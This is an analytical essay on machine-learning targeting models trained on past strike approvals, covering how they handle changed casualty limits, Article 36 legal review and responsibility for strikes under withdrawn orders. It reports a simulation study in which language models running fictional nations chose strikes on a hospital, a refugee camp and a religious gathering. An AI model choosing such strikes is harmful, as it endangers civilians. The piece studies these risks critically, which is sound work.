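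A targeting model need not meet the standard these tests set. An armed force can tolerate a model that still contains the old limit, provided the model does not apply it. The finding about further training matters more because it adds to the evidence that a later update using archived strikes could bring the old rule back, even without an attacker. Staff would need to test the model against the current rules after every such update.

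Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2026), in *OSR*, propose filtering the model's output without changing the model. When a company retires a category, the filter removes that category's share of the model's confidence and redistributes it among the others, to approximate a model that never learned the category. It needs neither the original training data nor retraining. The filter could help if a commander withdrew permission for a whole class of target, but lowering a casualty limit doesn't remove a category. Approving and refusing are both still possible answers, and the correct one changes in some cases.

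### When the rule leaves something out

People who write orders assume that officers already know a great deal, including that they may not bomb a hospital even if the order doesn't mention hospitals. A language model given the same order might not infer the same unstated rules.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured what language models choose in simulated wars. In each simulation, one model ran all six fictional nations as they responded to an air conflict over 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could take up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations.

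| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 |

The civilian targets included a refugee camp, a hospital and a religious gathering. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty figure based on past attacks. The average figure for the strikes models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

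Drinkall measured what models do by default, not whether they obey a stated limit. Strikes on civilian targets were rare even for Llama, given that six nations taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns can make 252 choices. Half the actions on the list were attacks, which Drinkall says may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human players for comparison. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

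Even so, the results suggest that a force should not count on a model to supply legal limits that its instructions omit. To test whether a model relies on stated rules, a force could run the same scenario with limits of 0, 5 and 20 expected deaths and count the choices that exceed the limit in each turn. If the choices barely changed with the limit, the model would not be using the rule. If breaches became more common in later turns, a limit given once at the start would not be enough. Drinkall describes a simpler test, in which Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful targeting orders and checked whether they refused. He argues that refusing obvious violations is not sufficient evidence of safe conduct.

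### A model that loosens as easily as it tightens

A model that follows any rule it receives will also follow a bad one. Chakrabarti and colleagues say their training method works the same whether or not a policy is wise, and they warn that governments could use such models to censor political speech. They suggest licences that forbid mass surveillance but admit that these are hard to enforce. A licence would do little to restrain an armed force that built its own model.

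The objection is serious for targeting. After the Israeli order of 7 October 2023, a model trained on pre-war decisions would have kept giving low scores to strikes that endangered 15 civilians, which might have given officers time to object. An adjustable system would have started recommending those strikes as soon as somebody entered the new limit.

But a model that is hard to change keeps applying the older policy, whether that policy is looser or stricter than the new one. A model trained on the decisions of October 2023 would have been slow to adapt to the tighter order of 5 November. Staff can also get round a model that has become too strict by submitting targets by hand. With an adjustable limit, each change can have a date and a responsible officer, whereas no officer signs off on an average of past approvals.

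Software could also make loosening harder than tightening, as the American chain of command usually does. If each of *k* levels of command enters its own limit, the system can apply

*N* = min(*N*₁, *N*₂, …, *N*ₖ).

Under this formula, any commander can lower the limit at once, and nobody can raise it above the number set by a higher headquarters. Commanders do not always want their subordinates to have this power to lower it, and the formula would have let subordinates in Afghanistan get round General Petraeus's 2010 limits on tightening the rules. The formula also does not stop an order from the top of the chain from raising every level's limit together.

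The remaining safeguard is a fixed set of legal checks that no commander's order can change. Software could block strikes on hospitals, schools and other places on the no-strike list, and require a lawyer to handle any claim that a site has lost its protection. The software could not calculate proportionality, because the law sets no number of deaths that is always acceptable or always excessive. A built-in maximum of 20 deaths might lead officers to assume that anything below it was lawful. Armed forces would also disagree about which checks to include, as the UN mission and the Pentagon did over strikes on people who processed drugs for the Taliban.

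A floor works only if the people who issue the limits cannot edit it and if the facts it relies on are right. The strike on the school in Minab would have passed such a check, because the targeting database still listed the building as part of a naval base.

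## Whether past approvals can justify what the model recommends now

A force could enforce its current casualty limit with a separate check and still use a model trained on old approvals to rank the strikes that pass. Anyone who defends that ranking has to explain why decisions made under other orders, at another stage of a war, are a good guide today. No armed force has publicly defended a model trained on approvals, so the three arguments below are ones a defender could make.

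### That approvals teach a machine the ethics of war

This argument has three premises:

1. Officers weigh civilian lives against military advantage when they decide on strikes.
2. The log of their decisions preserves that weighing.
3. A model trained on the log learns to weigh lives as the officers did.

The first premise is doubtful because officers often apply limits that someone else set. A mid-ranking Israeli officer who approved a strike endangering 15 civilians in October 2023, and had to refer an identical one to a superior in November, may have judged both strikes the same way. A defender can reply that an order permitting a strike doesn't usually require it, so an officer who refuses a permitted strike because of the people next door is using his own judgement. This is a good reply, but it applies only to refusals of permitted strikes.

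The second premise is doubtful because a log contains so little information. A bare refusal, for instance, is recorded without its reason. The best reply is that a developer can infer a trade-off nobody wrote down by looking at many decisions together, much as economists infer what people value from what they buy. Suppose that officers approve half of the proposed strikes on rocket launchers when they expect 4 civilian deaths, and half of those on senior commanders when they expect 12. A developer could infer that the officers value a commander about three times as much as a launcher.

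The inference fails if a limit of 5 was in force, because officers could not themselves have approved the strikes with 12 expected deaths. It also shows only how much weight officers gave to civilian lives, not whether that weight was right. A developer might still want to use it, because computational models of proportionality like the one Vestner describes need numerical weights for civilian harm and military advantage. But the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that comparing the two "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis".

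The third premise fails for pooled training, which produces an average that no officer applied. Even without pooling, a model can reproduce officers' answers without sharing their judgement. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, makes a related point about testing. If a weapon distinguishes fighters from civilians very accurately in trials but nobody can explain how, its compliance with the law "may be more luck than judgement".

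A defender can argue that civilians are no worse off if a machine without moral understanding makes the right decision. This is persuasive for routine cases but weaker for rare ones, because a model that has seen officers refuse to bomb hospitals learns that such approvals are extremely uncommon, not that they are forbidden. Officers also need moral judgement most in cases unlike anything in the log.

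### What refusals of permitted strikes could teach

Even if refusals of permitted strikes show personal judgement, a developer can't train a model on those refusals alone, because it would learn to refuse everything. The training data also needs to include permitted strikes that officers approved.

In the version of the worked example where officers approved 60 percent of permitted strikes, the log held 8,000 permitted strikes, of which officers approved 4,800 and refused 3,200. Suppose that they also recorded their reasons for refusing:

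| Reason for refusing a permitted strike | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Munitions or other priorities | 2,400 |
| Doubt about the target's identity | 500 |
| Too much civilian harm, although within the limit | 300 |

Without the reasons for the refusals, the model would mostly learn when bombs were short. If the developer had them, it could train on the approvals and only the 300 refusals that concern civilian harm.

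Suppose that all 300 refusals involved strikes with 6 to 20 expected deaths, which the rules allowed only while the limit was 20. Officers approved 1,440 strikes in that band, so its score would be 1,440 / 1,740 = 0.83. With a decision cut-off of 0.5, the model would recommend every strike in the band, and the refusals would not change its recommendations. It could reproduce the refusals only if its inputs distinguished the refused strikes from the approved ones, for example by recording whether children lived nearby.

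The developer could instead train the model on the stricter officers' decisions. In Gaza, some officers reportedly relaxed their standards after the Hamas attack while others tried to maintain them. But the logs don't show that the stricter officers were right. The developer would have to choose them by some moral standard from outside the data, and that standard would then have to justify the model's recommendations.

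The evidence of restraint would also come from an unrepresentative sample. Under a limit of 0, every permitted strike has no expected civilian deaths, so refusing one doesn't show how the officer weighed civilian lives. The only refusals that could show this come from periods with higher limits, when officers may have been under unusual pressure. A developer who kept only refusals would also leave out cases where officers used personal judgement to seek a strike, as Peter Gersten did when he asked superiors for permission to exceed the cut-off value.

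A model trained this way could still be useful as a warning. When a proposed strike resembled ones that officers had refused despite having the authority and the bombs, the software could flag it and show the officers' reasons. The old refusals would only have to justify a second look, so they wouldn't need to be correct. Reviewing a mistaken flag would take time, which matters little for a planned strike but a great deal when troops are under fire.

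### That labels from a lawful campaign are sound

Another defence is that if a campaign was lawful, its approvals were lawful, and an identical strike would be lawful now. A developer could then treat the approvals as correct answers.

People dispute the legality of some campaigns that could supply many labels. The Israeli military says it used lawful means and methods in Gaza, and critics disagree. Responsible Statecraft's opinion article *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* describes American strikes in Pakistan and Yemen that sometimes targeted people for being men of military age in a particular town. It warns that AI trained on those campaigns could do the same, though it does not identify a system trained on them.

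Leaving disputed strikes out of the training data would remove many of the hard cases. A defender of using past approvals can also reply that every force has to act on its own view of the law, but that argument doesn't work when data crosses borders. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the UN, warns that data gathered in one conflict may be unsuitable for testing systems meant for another. It cites a Reuters report that Ukraine had opened its battlefield data to allies' AI models. If a country shared strike approvals in the same way, its allies would also receive its view of who is a lawful target.

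Even an undisputed campaign can include unlawful strikes, because the law applies to each attack separately. The best defense of past approvals is that a lawyer advised on each deliberate strike. But the legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have decided in good faith with the information available, so a lawful approval can rest on an inaccurate file. The general who approved the Mosul strike of March 2017 did not know that civilians were in the building. Even if his approval was lawful, a model trained on it could learn that two days without video surveillance is no reason to delay a strike.

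The claim that an identical strike would still be lawful is the weakest part of the argument. The military advantage in a proportionality judgement depends on how the campaign is going. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, an object is a lawful target in the first place only if attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Take a hypothetical bridge:

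| Day | Situation | Expected civilian deaths | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | An enemy armoured column has to cross it tomorrow | 3 | Possibly a proportionate attack |
| Thursday | The column has crossed and the enemy no longer needs the bridge | 3 | Probably no longer a lawful target |

The target and the expected deaths are the same on both days, but a strike approved on Monday should not be approved on Thursday. Refusals go out of date too. If an enemy counter-attack made the bridge important again, a strike that a lawyer advised against on Thursday might become lawful the following week.

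The log could also record the military advantage that officers expected from each strike. The computational model that Vestner describes breaks this advantage down into factors such as ground gained, disruption to the enemy and protection of the attacker's own troops. If officers estimated these factors for every strike, a targeting model could learn how approvals change with them. But most of the factors depend on the state of the campaign that week, and officers would have to write down forecasts that they may now make only in their heads.

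The precautions the law requires can also change. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, argue that when technology makes extra precautions feasible for a force, the law can hold that force to a higher standard. On this view, a strike like one approved in 2016 might not be lawful in 2026 if staff now had a quick way to map nearby civilians and didn't use it. They note that the Pentagon says it has developed a layer of civilian information for Maven, but that nobody has independently verified its claims about this work.

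### That a human decision on every strike settles responsibility

The last argument is that it doesn't matter how the developer trained the model, even if the labels are flawed, because an officer still approves each strike and can reject a bad recommendation, and whoever makes the final decision is responsible for it.

Past approvals are difficult to use as justification because the model's ranking determines which strikes the officer considers. Suppose the software scores 1,000 possible targets and shows the officer the top 50. He approves 40 and refuses 10, but never sees the other 950.

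Additional Protocol I requires a commander who can choose between targets offering a similar military advantage to attack the one that endangers civilians least. The pooled model in the worked example gives the same score, 0.8, to strikes with 3 and 15 expected deaths. The top 50 strikes shown to the officer could therefore include some with 15 expected deaths and leave out equally valuable ones with 3, so he could not choose them.

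Commanders have always depended on staff to filter targets, which is the best argument for letting software do it. But staff can read a new order on the day it arrives, and a commander can ask them why they left a target out. A force could recover some of what it loses with software by sorting targets of similar value by expected harm and showing officers a random sample of the targets the software ranked too low to display.

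It is also doubtful that officers can judge each recommendation independently. In Articles of War's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that an algorithm's flag "does more than inform human decision-making; it shapes it". Their main example is Maven, but the most detailed allegations concern Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected members of armed groups. +972 Magazine, as summarised by Human Rights Watch, reported that intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person and often confirmed only that the target was male.

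The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, according to The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion. In Buchan's account, analysts review Lavender's suggestions, senior intelligence officers decide whom to target, and other staff plan the attack. Extra steps are a safeguard only if the people at each step recheck the evidence.

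A high number of strikes does not rule out careful review. Responsible Statecraft claims that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could probably provide. The average in Iran was lower. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Ten minutes is enough to read a file and compare it with an order, but not to discover that a building had become a school if the file didn't mention it.

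If a headquarters assigns too few reviewers, some of the responsibility lies with whoever made that choice. Human Rights Watch argues that a force can't create time pressure by adopting AI and then use that pressure to excuse skipping precautions.

Keeping the approving officer responsible doesn't require excusing whoever chose the training labels or left the model in use after the order changed. Those who would hold a single decision-maker responsible do have a good practical reason, because if responsibility is spread among developers, analysts and commanders, each can blame the others. Dorsey and Moffett also hold that relying on AI does not absolve commanders.

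### Whether a new order requires a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the treaty, but fewer than 20 are known to conduct such reviews, according to figures Buchan cites.

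The United States and Israel are not parties, but Buchan writes that both review new weapons, the United States as a matter of policy. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE contradicts him about Israel. Buchan quotes an Israeli statement that praises legal reviews but doesn't describe any, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only gives advice. Klonowska writes in her abstract, in the Asser Institute's *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems*, that this is unclear because the treaty doesn't define its terms. Buchan would include software that directly affects a force's ability to attack, so he counts Lavender but not a navigation aid. His test would also include a model that predicted approvals if officers used it to select targets.

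American practice may be narrower. US policy requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, according to Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. But Buchan says that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a model that recommends strikes.

If Article 36 does apply, Buchan argues, a reviewed system counts as new again only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require another review, but altering defensive cyber software so that it pursued attackers into their own networks would. He rejects the continuous review that some states and scholars favour. Australia's military, for example, plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

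Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, an article by a British barrister for defence firms, argues that a system can count as new after a software update that affects how it selects targets, or when it is used in a different environment or against a different class of target. The barrister concedes that the threshold is unsettled. He also has a commercial interest in persuading firms to seek legal advice early, but his reading is close to that of the British government, which promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

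None of these sources deals directly with a change in the rules of engagement. The table applies their tests to a model trained on approvals.

| Change | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The state accepts a new treaty that restricts such software | Yes | Its international obligations have changed, which is Buchan's test |
| The force uses the model against a new class of target | Probably | Pump Court Chambers and the British policy both treat a change of use as a reason |
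| The developer retrains the model on newer approvals | Disputed | It depends on whether the update materially changes how the model selects targets |
| Staff enter a new limit in a separate check | Probably not | The software works as before |
| A commander issues a new order and nobody changes the software | Probably not, unless the old review relied on the old order | Rules of engagement are national orders and not international obligations |

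The exception in the last row could be important. Buchan explains that a reviewer may approve a weapon with conditions, which the force then writes into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. For example, a reviewer might find that the estimates feeding a model are reliable only for strikes with up to 5 expected deaths, and approve the model only for those strikes. If the force writes that condition into its rules, a commander who later replaces the rules with an order allowing 20 expected deaths may delete the condition without knowing that the legal approval depended on it. The force could prevent this by marking such conditions or keeping them in a document that commanders don't routinely revise.

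Reviewers consider only normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's guidance, *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*. If a force's rules change every few months and retraining takes weeks, advice based on withdrawn orders is an expected part of using the model. The first review should therefore cover it, even if the force calls it misuse. The reviewer would have to predict how the model behaves after a change of rules, which is difficult because machine learning systems often give no explanation of their outputs. Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* makes that point about AI reviews in general.

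Even a thorough Article 36 review would miss much of the problem, because it tests software against international law, not a commander's orders. A model that still recommended strikes with up to 20 expected deaths after a commander lowered the limit to 5 might comply with the law, so a reviewer could approve it even though its recommendations violated the order.

### Who answers for advice under a withdrawn order

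Suppose a commander lowers the limit on expected deaths from 20 to 5 on Monday, and nobody updates the software. On Wednesday the software recommends a strike with 15 expected deaths, the officer on duty approves it, and 15 people die.

The officer has exceeded his orders and can face military discipline. But he has not necessarily committed a war crime, because a strike that exceeds the limit may still be proportionate.

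Additional Protocol I makes superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach of the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol if they knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that it was about to happen and did not take the feasible steps to prevent it. Leaving outdated software in use could count as such a failure, but the provision would apply to the commander only if the strike was unlawful. If the strike was lawful, he would answer to his own superiors for allowing the software to undermine his order. The state is responsible under the treaty for everything its armed forces do.

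The developer's position is less clear. The barrister from Pump Court Chambers writes that courts in several jurisdictions have been willing to question companies, and the people who run them, about what they supplied and what they knew, but he names no cases. A contractor that had warned its customer to retrain or switch off the model after every new order would presumably be in a stronger position than one that had not.

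Responsible Statecraft argues that mistakes made during training are hard to trace because they happen years before a strike. An error caused by a withdrawn order should be easier to trace than most, because the order, the training data and the recommendation can all carry dates. An investigator who had those dates could see that the model was outdated. It would be harder to establish whether anyone responsible for the model had noticed.

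A 2026 article in The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to judge a recommendation from an ally's model. He asks his legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" According to the article, Australian commanders in coalitions answer to Australian law but in practice work to whichever standard the partner built into the tool. If the partner had trained the model on its own past approvals, the recommendation could reflect an earlier version of another country's rules.

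The article suggests that the legal officer ask every time whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike. It also proposes a warning when the training data came from a partner or an unknown source, or when the model has had a recent update. A model not updated since the last order might trigger none of these warnings, so a force would also need one for training data older than the current order. The article notes that Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 commits to a legal review when a system is acquired, and proposes that the military also define when an updated or retrained model needs another.

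Official policies on military AI barely address outdated orders. The Cove quotes the US requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and the British one for "appropriate human oversight". An officer could meet either requirement while reviewing a list that an outdated model had ranked. The simplest remedy may be for any order that changes a limit to name an officer who has to confirm, by a stated hour, that staff have updated the software or switched it off.

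Campaigners and some scholars want much more. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states put safeguards such as traceability in place. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision, wants rules that stop AI systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. Responsible Statecraft calls for independent investigations modelled on those for air accidents. A moratorium would prevent a model from applying a withdrawn rule, but staff could still act on old target lists that include strikes approved under that rule.

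Shoker and Dorsey argue that states should prove before deployment that their systems can operate within the law, and that tests should cover the software, data, operators, command structure and pace of work together. A test of whether a system still follows outdated orders would be fairly easy to design. During an exercise, a commander could change a limit without warning the software team, and observers could measure how long recommendations and approvals kept following the old one.

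### When the old labels are too restrained

Some commanders would have the opposite worry, that a model trained on past approvals might give low scores to lawful strikes they needed in a war against a major power. The United States and its allies would have many approvals from campaigns against insurgents and armed groups, in which they controlled the air and could often wait for a better moment to strike. Against a major power, waiting could be far more dangerous.

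This worry is partly justified, because proportionality depends on the advantage expected at the time. Destroying a bridge to stop an armoured division may justify more civilian harm than destroying the same bridge in a campaign against insurgents. The old refusals may have been lawful and careful when officers made them, but that alone does not make them correct now.

Public evidence for the worry is limited and indirect. According to Shoker and Dorsey, who criticise him for it, defence secretary Pete Hegseth has described safety and legal practices as "operational risks". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued similarly against the zero limit in the campaign against Islamic State. Neither man was talking about training labels. Deptula's point that a longer war also kills civilians deserves weight, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe the shorter war he has in mind.

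Human Rights Watch fears that the use of AI will gradually lower the standard of civilian protection, and it wants states to set out in doctrine how they will maintain that standard. Whether this conflicts with the commander's worry depends on which standard is meant. He has to meet the legal minimum in any war. He may lawfully depart from the stricter practice of an earlier campaign, but he should have to do so in an order that others can read and challenge.

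Submitting targets by hand to get around an over-cautious model works for a few dozen a day but probably not for a thousand. The separate check on casualty limits can stop a strike that the model ranks too high, but it can't move up a lawful one that should have ranked higher.
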